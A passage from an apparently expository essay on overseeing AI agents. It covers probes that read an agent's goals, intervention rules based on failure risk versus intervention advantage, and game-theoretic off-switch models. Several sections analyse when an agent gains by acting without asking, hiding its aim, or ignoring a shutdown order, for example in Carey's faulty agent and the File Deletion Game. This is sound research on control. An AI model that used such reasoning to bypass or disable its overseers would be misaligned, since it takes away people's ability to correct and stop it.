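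These tools reflect a change of direction at the laboratories. By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to working on specific safety problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey announced a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months.

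One reason to examine an agent's internals is that written reasoning is becoming less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Tools that translate activations into text already underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but Lindsey reports that they are not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence.

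### How early the readings came

Several of these experiments did read something about a target before the agent reached it, but in very different kinds of agent.

| Agent | What the researchers read | When |
|---|---|---|
| Maze network, trained only on mazes | which object's position it tracks | after one move in each of 1,500 mazes |
| GPT-OSS-20B on a grid | the approximate goal square and the next moves | before each move |
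| Language model writing code | the next sub-goal, in words | before it starts on that sub-goal |
| Continuous-thought model | signs of misaligned reasoning | early in its reasoning, before the answer |

In the timing condition, the detection time d can be very short once a probe exists, because applying it takes a single small calculation. Collecting labelled examples and training the probe takes longer, and an overseer can do this in advance only for targets it has thought of. For a new kind of target, d also includes the time this takes. In the maze experiment, this meant collecting 1,500 more first moves, which is trivial in a simulator but may be impossible with an agent that is already deployed.

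Neither the maze experiments nor the grid study required anyone to evaluate the target and stop the agent before a deadline. The grid results also suggest that an overseer would often have to act on an uncertain reading of the target, since the probe's best guess on the largest grids was the wrong square four times out of five.

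## Deciding whether to intervene

Suppose an overseer estimates that an agent has an 82% chance of failing at its task. To decide whether to intervene, the overseer also needs to know what intervening would achieve. A more capable agent might be able to finish the task, or the first agent might already have made it impossible for any agent to finish.

A common approach with language-model agents is to intervene whenever the estimated risk of failure crosses a threshold. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, worked out what an overseer can lose by doing this and measured the loss in experiments.

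### Failure risk and intervention advantage

Let h be the history of a run up to the moment of decision. The overseer chooses an action a, such as letting the agent continue, handing the task to a stronger agent, or stopping the run. U_a(h) is the utility of the rest of the run after that choice, including any costs. Zhang and colleagues define three quantities:

p_fail(h) = Pr(U_continue(h) ≤ 0 | h)

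Q_a(h) = E[U_a(h) | h]

τ_i(h) = Q_i(h) − Q_continue(h)

The failure probability is the chance that the run ends with no positive utility if the agent continues. The value of action a is its expected utility from this point on. The intervention advantage is the value of intervention i minus the value of letting the agent continue. The failure probability depends only on what the agent would do if left alone, while the advantage also depends on what the intervention would achieve.

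Suppose a household robot has to fetch a mug. In state A, it keeps searching the wrong cupboards and has an 18% chance of finding the mug in time, but a stronger agent would succeed 90% of the time. In state B, the robot has dropped the mug, which has an 82% chance of being broken. Either agent will deliver the mug if it is intact, and neither can if it is broken. The robot's chance of failing is 82% in both states.

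Suppose success is worth 1, failure −1 and stopping 0, and handing over subtracts 0.05. Continuing is then worth 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64 in both states. Handing over is worth 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.75 in state A and 0.18 − 0.82 − 0.05 = −0.69 in state B.

| Action | Value in state A | Value in state B |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| Hand over | 0.75 | −0.69 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

Compared with letting the run continue, handing over gains 1.39 in state A and loses 0.05 in state B. If the two states are equally common, an overseer that can tell them apart hands over in A, stops in B, and averages 0.375 per run. An overseer that knows only the failure probability, which is the same in both states, has to do the same thing in both. If it hands over whenever that probability exceeds 0.7, it averages 0.03, which is 0.345 less than the first overseer. If its threshold is 0.9, it lets both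 runs continue and averages 1.015 less than the first overseer.

The loss also depends on which interventions are available. If the overseer couldn't stop a run, its best option in state B would be to let the robot continue. Handing over in both states would then lose only 0.025 on average, because the unnecessary handover in state B would lose 0.05.

### What the overseer's information must preserve

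An overseer rarely uses the whole history. It uses some summary g(h), such as a risk score, the output of a probe or a few numbers together. Zhang and colleagues call a summary *sufficient for control* if some rule d, using only the summary, picks a best action with probability 1:

Pr[d(g(h)) ∈ A\*(h)] = 1

where A\*(h) is the set of actions with the highest value.

Their first proposition covers the binary case, in which the overseer can only continue or make one kind of intervention. The summary is sufficient if and only if there is a set of states E that the overseer can identify from g alone, with

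{τ > 0} ⊆ E ⊆ {τ ≥ 0}

apart from cases with probability zero. The overseer intervenes in the states in E. These must include every state in which intervening helps and none in which it does harm, and ties can go either way. A single correct yes or no would be enough, even if it gave no indication of how likely the agent was to fail.

If a summary is not sufficient, the loss is

Gap(g) = V\* − V_g

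where V\* = E[max_a Q_a(h)] and V_g = E[max_a E[Q_a(h) | g(h)]]. To calculate V\*, we pick the best action in each state and then average. To calculate V_g, we first average each action's value over all the states that share a summary, then pick one action for the whole group. In the mug example, V\* is 0.375 and V_g is 0.03. The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the summary is sufficient. More data can't close it, since even an overseer that knows the exact failure probability has the same gap.

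Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the loss. Suppose one action beats every alternative by at least γ in some states, and a different action does so in others. Among the states that share a summary, let q_a and q_b be the proportions of the first and second kind. Any fixed rule based on the summary then loses at least γ × E[min(q_a, q_b)]. In the mug example, γ is 0.64 and each proportion is one half, so the bound is 0.32, slightly below the actual loss of 0.345.

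### Why recalibration does not help

A risk score is calibrated if, for example, 82% of the runs that score 0.82 really do fail. Developers often correct an overconfident score by passing it through a strictly increasing function T, which changes the numbers but keeps them in the same order. For any threshold t,

T(g(h)) > T(t) if and only if g(h) > t

Every threshold on the new score therefore selects the same runs as some threshold on the old one. If T turns 0.82 into 0.6, the score becomes 0.6 in both state A and state B, and the overseer still can't distinguish them.

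Recalibration can help an overseer with a fixed threshold. If the overseer always intervenes above 0.7, recalibrating a score from 0.82 to 0.6 stops it from intervening. But if the overseer can choose its threshold, no threshold on the recalibrated score can do better than the best threshold on the original.

### Trying each action from the same state

To measure the loss, researchers need to know what would have happened under each action, but ordinary records contain only the outcome of the action taken. Zhang and colleagues therefore replayed agents' runs in simulated environments. They returned each run to a chosen point, checked that every step matched the original, and then tried continuing, handing over and stopping from there. Other researchers have since used replay as a benchmark's scoring rule.

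The outcomes served as training data for a controller, the program that makes the overseer's decision. In use, the controller decides using only the history so far, without trying anything out.

They scored each controller π by its regret, the utility it lost compared with the best available action at each of N decision points:

R(π) = (1/N) Σ [max_a u_a(h_i) − u_π(h_i)]

Here u_a(h_i) is the utility that action a produced from point i, and u_π(h_i) is the utility of the action the controller chose. Each action was tried only once, so luck affects the results, and the "best" action is picked with hindsight. This inflates every controller's regret but not the differences between controllers. Repeating the trials five times at 72 points changed the best action at only 3 of them.

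The method needs an environment that researchers can reset exactly. They can do this easily in a simulator, but they can't unsend a real email to find out what would have happened without it.

### Results on household tasks

The main experiments used ALFWorld, a simulation in which an agent carries out household tasks by text command. The agents were two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A handover passed the task to the simulator's expert planner. As in the mug example, success scored 1, failure −1 and stopping 0, and a handover subtracted 0.05. Each step also subtracted 0.01.

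Zhang and colleagues trained several predictors that differed only in what they learned to predict. Each used the same 26 features of the run, such as the step number, the type of action and the agent's stated confidence. Two thresholds on the prediction determined which of the three actions to take. The last predictor in the table made two predictions, so it needed a different rule. The second test used decision points spread through each run.

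| What the predictor learned to predict | Regret, main test | Regret, second test |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent would fail | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| The utility of continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether a handover would succeed | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| The intervention advantage | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| The utility of a handover | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| The utilities of continuing and of a handover | 0.069 | 0.095 |

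Predicting the utility of a handover instead of predicting failure removed about four fifths of the regret in the main test. In the second test, an overseer that always handed over would have had a regret of 0.263, lower than that of an overseer using the failure predictor.

Predicting the advantage of a handover worked less well than predicting its utility, probably because there is a third option, stopping. If a handover is worth −0.2 and continuing −0.8, the advantage of handing over is 0.6, but the best choice is to stop, which an overseer can't tell from the advantage alone.

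The failure predictor did badly because different high-risk states called for opposite actions. Where its score was above 0.7, handing over was best at 46% of the points and stopping at 48%, and both kinds of points occurred all along the scale. As the theory predicts, recalibration reduced the calibration error of the agents' stated confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but the regret of a controller that used this confidence stayed at 0.318.

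These results assume a very capable expert. They held up when the planner took random steps up to 40% of the time. But when it stopped after two or three steps, predicting only the result of a handover did worse on average than predicting failure. Only the predictor of both utilities still did better than predicting failure.

Zhang and colleagues then tested controllers on 300 new tasks, with handovers going to GPT-5.4. The controllers could now act after every step, so their decisions affected what happened next.

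| Policy | Success | Handed over | Stopped | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 24% | 0% | 0% | −0.719 |
| Always hand over | 40% | 100% | 0% | −0.391 |
| Decide by failure risk | 37% | 48% | 27% | −0.146 |
| Decide by predicted results of each action | 45% | 35% | 28% | 0.020 |
| Stop after the first step | 0% | 0% | 100% | −0.010 |

The controller that predicted the results of each action succeeded more often than the one that used failure risk, and it handed over less often. It even succeeded more often than a policy of always handing over, presumably because the small models finish some tasks that GPT-5.4 would fail.

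But its utility was barely higher than that of giving up after one step, partly because a failure subtracts as much utility as a success adds, and these agents fail often. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better handovers and how much from stopping at better times.

### When failure risk is a good enough guide

The gains were smaller on three other benchmarks. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of science experiments, the new controller reduced regret from 0.245 to 0.169. On GSM8K's maths problems, it reduced regret from 0.423 to 0.394. On HotpotQA's multi-step questions, it reduced regret from 0.436 to 0.417, a difference that could be due to chance.

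A large gain is possible only if the intervention helps in some states and the failure score groups together states that need different actions. The second condition barely held in ScienceWorld, where adding the other features to the failure score hardly improved predictions of the best action.

On GSM8K and HotpotQA, the intervention was to ask the same model to check its answer, which may not have helped much. To test this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the check with one that always gave the right answer. The gain rose from 0.028 to 0.127 on GSM8K, which suggests that the weak check had limited the gain there. On HotpotQA it rose only from 0.043 to 0.052, so the failure score may already have contained most of the information needed to decide whether to intervene.

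With a perfect check, the failure probability p is all the overseer needs, so this test can't show that p lacks information. Checking is then always worth 0.9 and continuing is worth 1 − 1.5p, so the overseer should check whenever p exceeds 1/15. More generally, a threshold on risk works when the intervention advantage rises steadily with risk, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*.

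Evidence about people is mixed on whether to target interventions by predicted outcome or by predicted effect. In a field experiment on reminders to renew student financial aid, *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) found that targeting the students least likely to renew did significantly worse than targeting those whom a reminder was predicted to help most. But in an advertising example from *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021), a simpler model that predicted who would buy without seeing an advert chose better targets than one that estimated the advert's effect, because the features that predicted buying also predicted the effect.

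### Interventions that cause failures

An intervention can also spoil a run that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to predict failure and had it interrupt agents, either by undoing their last action or by adding a warning. Given one failing and one successful run, the critic would rank the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. Yet undoing actions reduced the success rate of one model, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38% on HotpotQA.

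Let p be the proportion of runs that would fail without the critic, r the proportion of those that it rescues, and d the proportion of the other runs that it spoils. The success rate changes by pr − (1 − p)d, so the critic helps only if

p > d / (r + d)

In a trial of 50 ALFWorld tasks with the model Qwen-3-8B, r was about 12% and d about 56%, which gives a threshold of 82%. The model failed on 89% of tasks, so Vasudev and colleagues predicted a small benefit. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best version of the critic raised success by 2.8 percentage points.

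Better prediction would not have helped much. Even a critic that interrupted only runs that were going to fail would have raised scores on HotpotQA by 4 to 8 points, because the agents often failed even after a correction.

The damage from an unnecessary intervention depends on the agent and on the kind of intervention. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested supervisors that could replace one action during simulated office work. Their interventions in runs that were going to succeed changed the average success rate by less than one point.

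### When to stop an agent that may have a bad target

An overseer worried about a bad target needs q, the probability that the target is bad. The failure probability may be the wrong one to use, because an agent with a bad target may be very likely to succeed at what it is doing.

Suppose it can only stop the agent or let it run. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, the utility lost by stopping a harmless agent. Let M be the cost of a miss, the utility lost by letting a bad one run when the overseer could have stopped it. The intervention advantage of stopping is then

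τ_stop = qM − (1 − q)F

and stopping is worthwhile if

q > F / (F + M)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%, and the overseer should stop many agents that are almost certainly harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the same kind of threshold and gives the example of a bank, which can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. If the overseer treats a miss as infinitely bad, the threshold is zero, and it has to stop every agent unless it is certain the agent is harmless, as in the weaker version of Colognese's proposal.

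Calibration does matter here, because the costs fix the threshold. Suppose a detector learned from examples in which half the agents had bad targets, and it reports a 95% probability that a new agent has one. The new agent comes from a population in which only one in 1,000 agents has a bad target. Elkan shows how to correct for such a change. A 95% probability is odds of 19 to 1, and correcting for the new base rate divides these odds by 999, which gives a probability of about 1.9%. The overseer should still stop the agent if the threshold is 1%, but not if it is 5%.

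Irreversible harm affects this calculation in two ways. It makes a miss more costly, which lowers the threshold. But stopping the agent helps only before the point of no return. Let H be the size of the harm and s the probability that stopping the agent now would still prevent it. Then M = sH, and the threshold becomes

F / (F + sH)

With F = 1 and H = 99, the threshold is 1% if stopping is certain to work, about 9% if it has a 10% chance of working, and about 50% if it has a 1% chance. If stopping cannot work (s = 0), it is never worthwhile. The right decision can therefore differ between two agents that are equally likely to have a bad target, as it does for the two robots with the mug.

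Delays in monitoring reduce s. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, the company's monitor may identify a problem only after the agent has acted, and stopping the agent does not undo the action.

The formula also applies only when the overseer has to decide now. If it can wait for more evidence, Lin and colleagues treat the decision as an optimal-stopping problem, in which waiting brings information but risks an irreversible action. Suppose the probability q that the agent is bad is 5%, and the losses are again 1 for stopping a good agent and 99 for failing to stop a bad one. Suppose also that stopping now would certainly work, and that one more observation will settle whether the agent is bad. Stopping now has an expected loss of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. Waiting has an expected loss of 0.05 × 99 × w = 4.95w, where w is the chance that a bad agent takes an irreversible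 action in the meantime. Waiting is better if w is below about 19%, even though q is five times the 1% threshold for stopping.

### Agents that hide their aim

Zhang and colleagues studied agents that made mistakes while trying to do their assigned tasks. Their results don't show how well the same controllers would handle an agent that hides a bad target. One of the 26 features was the agent's stated confidence, which such an agent could misreport, and most of the others described actions or text that it could make look normal.

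The training data would be unreliable too, because an agent that recognised the replays as tests could teach the controller that letting it continue is safe.

Intervention advantage is still defined for such an agent, but its value is harder to determine. The calculations above treat Q_continue(h) as fixed for a given history. If the agent adapts to the overseer's rule, Q_continue(h) can change whenever the overseer adopts a new threshold, so values measured under the old threshold may no longer hold.

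## Agents that can choose to defer: the off-switch game

An agent that can disable its off switch also decides whether the overseer gets the chance to intervene. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this decision as a game between a human (the overseer) and a robot (the agent).

The agent is considering an action that has utility U for the overseer. The overseer knows U, but the agent has only a probability distribution over U. The agent moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for the overseer to allow or stop it. The table shows the payoff, which is the same for both players.

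| Agent's move | If the overseer would stop it | If the overseer would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | U |

Unlike the maze runner, this agent has no rival target. It wants whatever the overseer wants, but is unsure what that is.

### Why waiting is best

A rational overseer who knows U allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting therefore yields max(U, 0), which is never less than U and never less than 0. The same must hold on average:

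E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two moves. Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the overseer stops the action whenever it would do harm.

Waiting is strictly better than acting whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out well or badly, but the margin shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that U is +10 rather than -10, waiting has an expected value of 9.9 and acting has one of 9.8.

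The result depends on the overseer's decision being informative about whether the action is right. If a coin toss decided whether the agent was stopped, waiting in the first example would be worth 1, and the agent would do better to act, which is worth 2. This agent treats being stopped as evidence that its action was wrong, whereas the earlier coffee-fetching robot had a reason to disable its switch because it took for granted that fetching coffee was right.

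### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The shared payoff comes from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a more general model that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) had introduced a few months earlier in a paper of the same name. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers someone's reward function from their behaviour, assuming that they act efficiently. A robot that watched someone make coffee and adopted the inferred function would try to get coffee for itself. Efficient behaviour can also be a poor lesson, since someone making coffee quickly doesn't stop to show where the spare beans are.

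CIRL is a Markov decision process with two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ describes the human's preferences. Only the human observes θ. The robot can earn more reward for both if it knows θ, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without anyone programming either aim.

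In one example, a human makes two office supplies and a robot then makes many more. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The true value of θ is 0.52, but the robot initially considers all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer that paperclips are better and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot can infer that the human has little preference between them and make 50 of each, worth 50. The human's own items are then worth 0.04 less, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

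The off-switch game is a very small version of this. The agent proposes one action, and the overseer can teach it only by allowing or stopping that action.

### Overseers that make mistakes

If the overseer sometimes makes the wrong choice, the agent may do better not to ask. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the value of waiting for any belief and any error rates. Let p be the probability that the action is good, G its average benefit if it is good, and L its average harm if it is bad. Let ε₁ be the chance that the overseer stops a good action and ε₂ the chance that it allows a bad one. Waiting is then worth

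p(1 − ε₁)G − (1 − p)ε₂L

(This follows their proof. The theorem as printed has the wrong probability in the second term.)

In the example with +10 and −10, if both error rates are ε, waiting is worth 6 − 10ε. Acting is still worth 2, so the agent stops deferring once ε exceeds 40%. When the possible gain and loss are equal and the agent leans towards acting, it defers only if ε < 1 − p, that is, if the overseer's error rate is lower than the agent's own estimate of its chance of being wrong. For example, an agent that is 99% confident will bypass an overseer that errs 2% of the time.

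Sometimes we would want an agent not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the car's confidence has to be justified.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small chance of a misleading answer can make an assistant better off not asking. In its example, an assistant is considering booking a hotel for someone and believes that the booking's value to them is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. The expected value is 40 if the assistant books at once and 40.5 if it asks first and gets a reliable answer. If the answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, perhaps because the person is unsure what they want, the assistant does better to book without asking.

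Neth also points out that deferring is different from learning. An agent that could hear the answer and then decide for itself would never expect to do worse by hearing it. With a 2% error rate, the assistant would hear a refusal and book anyway. Some agents that give extra weight to the worst case would rather not learn at all if the information might mislead them.

The off-switch game was appealing because designers would not need to specify the overseer's preferences correctly, since the agent would defer. But if the overseer can make mistakes, whether the agent defers depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences, and Neth suspects that these beliefs are as hard to specify as the preferences themselves. I think this is the most damaging of the objections about error, because better overseers would reduce the problem without removing it.

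### Agents that are certain, and payoffs that differ

An agent that is certain of U gains nothing by asking. If it is sure that U is +10, acting and waiting are both worth 10 with a perfect overseer, and any chance that the overseer errs makes waiting worse. An agent may become certain by learning. A comment on Freedman and Gleave's essay *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022) describes an AI that is convinced someone loves vanilla ice cream. If that person begs for chocolate, the AI may conclude that they are biased against admitting their plain tastes. The essay itself shows that deferral can also fail if the game repeats or if asking reduces the payoff, and *The Oversight Game* (2025) includes that reduction in a repeated model.

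Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more readily but propose worse actions, particularly when it had many to choose from.

The result also fails if the agent's payoff differs from the overseer's. Carey (2017) gives an example in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* with a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the human knows which, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips a sign, so the agent values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54.

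The faulty agent prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so it ignores an order to shut down, which could only give it information about θ. In the 5% of cases where the agent is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50. This lowers the human's expected payoff by 2.5, more than the other cases can add.

A hard-coded rule to obey shutdown orders works better. The human can order the safe action and shut down any agent that disobeys, for an average payoff of 0.9. But the faulty agent will avoid the situation in which the switch works if it can. Carey also considers rewarding the agent for shutting down. A large reward makes correctly programmed agents shut down too, while one that only matches what the agent would otherwise have received fails if the agent gains even slightly from avoiding the switch.

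### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the overseer knows everything relevant that the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption but keep the shared payoff and the rational overseer. Their game consists of:

- a finite set of states, with a probability for each
- a rule that gives, for each state, the joint probabilities of what the overseer and the agent observe
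- two payoffs for each state S, u_a(S) if the action goes ahead and u_o(S) if it does not.

The state is random, and each player sees only its own observation. The agent then acts, switches itself off or waits. If it waits, the overseer allows or stops the action. Both players know the rules and play only once, and waiting itself does not lower the payoff. An optimal policy pair, with one policy for each player, gives the highest expected payoff.

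In the File Deletion Game, an agent has some code that should delete files from the overseer's computer. Only the overseer knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the payoff from running the code. Not running it is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
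|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the agent always waits. An overseer with version 1.0 would get a payoff of +3 or −5 by agreeing, so it refuses. An overseer with version 2.0 would get −1 or +5, so it agrees. The average payoff over the four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Suppose the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The overseer still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal policy pair. The whole gain comes from legacy code on version 1.0, which the overseer would have stopped by mistake. On version 2.0, the overseer would have allowed the legacy code anyway, so running it without asking does no extra harm.

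An agent can therefore avoid shutdown for the overseer's benefit, even though the overseer is rational and the two want exactly the same thing. If the agent's observation adds nothing to the overseer's, this is never necessary, because some optimal pair of policies has the agent always wait. If the overseer's observation adds nothing to the agent's, some optimal pair has the agent never wait.

### More information, but not always more deferral

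Garber and colleagues also show when one observation structure gives at least as high an optimal payoff as another in these games, whatever the probabilities and payoffs. This holds if and only if the second structure is a "coordinated garbling" of the first, meaning that adding noise to each player's observation separately can turn the first into the second. The noise added to one player's observation may depend on a random draw shared by both players, but not on the other player's observation.

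The restriction matters because some processing that looks like noise passes information between the players. Suppose each player sees one of two coin tosses, and the action is worth 2 if the coins differ and −1 if they match. The most they can get on average is 3/4. If instead the agent learns nothing and the overseer learns only whether the coins differ, neither player sees a coin, but they can get 1 on average because the overseer knows whether the action is worth taking.

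A similar theorem covers communication before the players act. If sending messages doesn't reduce the payoff, a larger set of possible messages never lowers the optimal payoff, because the players can ignore the extra ones.

Neither theorem implies that the agent will defer more. In a variant of the file game with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the agent always waits if the overseer knows only the first digit. If the overseer knows the full version number, the optimal payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the agent runs one of the two types of code without asking. Giving the agent less information can also make it defer less.

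### How limited communication can reduce deferral

The next example simplifies one from Garber and colleagues' proof. It also changes three payoffs, because under the published ones an agent that always waits can do equally well. The agent knows which of three scripts it has, the overseer knows which of four computers the script will run on, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

| | Script X | Script Y | Script Z |
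|---|---|---|---|
| Computer 1 | 5 | −10 | −3 |
| Computer 2 | −10 | 5 | −3 |
| Computer 3 | −10 | −10 | 4 |
| Computer 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without messages, the agent's best policy is to always wait. The overseer then allows a script only on computer 4, so the average payoff is 30/12 = 2.5. If the agent ran Z without asking and waited with the other scripts, the average would be 28/12.

If the agent can send one of two messages, it can use them to tell the overseer whether it has X or Y, which are disastrous on the wrong computer, and run Z without asking. X and Y contribute 15 each and Z contributes 8, for an average of 38/12, or about 3.17. If the agent always waited, Z would have to share a message with another script, and the best possible average would be 37/12. With a third message, the agent can identify every script and again wait every time, for an average of 44/12.

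The agent therefore goes from deferring in every case to deferring in two thirds of cases when it has two messages to choose from, and it defers in every case again when it has three. In Garber and colleagues' version, the share of cases in which the agent defers can be arbitrarily close to zero. If an overseer gives an agent a narrow reporting channel and the agent then defers less often, it may be making the best use of that channel.

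An agent can also convey information by waiting. In the File Deletion Game, an overseer who knows the agent's policy can infer from the agent's question that the code is modern. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) shows what can happen if the overseer doesn't draw such inferences. A warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, and values the action at 430 if it is safe and −840 if it is not. The expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so the operator would approve it.

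The robot's sensors show that the shelf will collapse. But asking carries a penalty of 100, and the operator would say yes anyway, so the robot goes ahead. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator takes the question as a warning and stops the action. Tong's robot can only act or ask, whereas the agent in the original game could also switch itself off.

### Why behaviour doesn't reveal the reason

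A second agent in the File Deletion Game could get +1 whenever legacy code runs, on either version, and share the overseer's payoffs only for modern code. Its best policy would also be to run legacy code without asking and to wait with modern code. The two agents would behave identically, even though only the first shares the overseer's payoffs for both kinds of code.

The overseer's experience could easily mislead it. On version 2.0, the overseer loses 1 whenever the agent acts without asking and gains 5 whenever the agent asks and the overseer agrees, so the agent appears to ask permission only for things it knows the overseer will like. On version 1.0, the same policy looks ideal, because the agent runs useful code without asking and asks about code that would crash the computer.

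An overseer that could read the agent's internals might tell the two apart by checking how the agent scores legacy code on version 2.0. The first agent would score it −1 and the second +1.

The overseer could also change the game so that the agent can report its full observation without reducing the payoff. Always waiting then achieves the highest possible payoff, which is 2 in the File Deletion Game. The overseer can therefore forbid the agent to act without asking and still get the highest payoff, so an agent that acts without asking anyway no longer has an innocent reason to. This relies on the agent's reports being true, and an agent whose payoffs differ from the overseer's may have a reason to lie.

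Garber and colleagues note that a payoff function may not capture all of a person's preferences. An agent that maximises the shared payoff in the table by bypassing the overseer could therefore override a preference that the table leaves out.

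## Repeated oversight when attention is costly

In the off-switch game, the agent decides once whether to defer. An agent that manages someone's email or code faces that decision at every step, and each question it asks uses some of the overseer's attention. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this repeated decision.

At each step, a trained policy, called the base policy, proposes an action. This policy stays unchanged throughout. The agent then either plays (carries out the action) or asks, and at the same time the human chooses to trust or to oversee.

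| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The action goes ahead | The human corrects it |

A correction, which may be a safer action or a shutdown, happens only if the agent asks and the human oversees. The off-switch game is the single-round special case in which the human always oversees and can only allow the action or stop it.

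### Markov potential games

The Oversight Game is a Markov game, which is a Markov decision process with more than one player. In state s, the agent chooses a_A and the human chooses a_H. Both choices affect the probability P(s′ | s, a_A, a_H) of moving to state s′, and each player i has a reward R_i(s, a_A, a_H). If the players follow policies π_A and π_H, player i's value is the expected total of its discounted rewards:

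V_i(π_A, π_H) = E[R_i at step 0 + γ × (R_i at step 1) + γ² × (R_i at step 2) + ...]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The policies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only its own policy.

Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define the special class that the theorem below needs. A game belongs to it if there is one function Φ, the potential, that tracks both players' gains. Whenever one player changes its policy and the other does not, Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's value, from every starting state. Each value then splits into the potential and a remainder that the player's own policy cannot affect:

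V_A(π_A, π_H) = Φ(π_A, π_H) + U_A(π_H)

V_H(π_A, π_H) = Φ(π_A, π_H) + U_H(π_A)

Compatible rewards at each step don't guarantee that a game has a potential. In one of Leonardos and colleagues' examples, the first player gets 2 for every step in state 0 and the second gets 2 for every step in state 1. Their actions don't affect these rewards, so the players have no conflict within either state. But their actions determine the next state, and whatever fixed action the first player picks, the second can pick one that leads to state 1. Their interests therefore conflict over the whole run, and the game has no potential.

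### The local alignment theorem

Take two policies for the agent that are identical except in one state, where one plays and the other asks. Write them as "play" and "ask", and keep the human's policy fixed. The theorem needs the game to have a potential, and it needs what Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption:

U_H(play) ≥ U_H(ask)

This rules out cases where being asked benefits the human in a way that the potential doesn't include. The theorem is that if playing is at least as good for the agent as asking, it is also at least as good for the human.

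The proof takes two steps. The agent's remainder U_A depends only on the human's policy, which hasn't changed, so

Φ(play) − Φ(ask) = V_A(play) − V_A(ask) ≥ 0

The change in the human's value is

V_H(play) − V_H(ask) = [Φ(play) − Φ(ask)] + [U_H(play) − U_H(ask)]

The first bracket is not negative because of the previous line, and the second is not negative by assumption.

A single round shows how restrictive the two conditions are. Suppose a correction raises the agent's payoff by g_A and the human's by g_H, while asking lowers them by c_A and c_H. If the human oversees with probability x and the agent plays instead of asking, the agent gains c_A − x·g_A and the human gains c_H − x·g_H. The changes in Φ around the four cells of the table must sum to zero, which requires g_A = g_H. The ask-burden assumption then reduces to c_H ≥ c_A.

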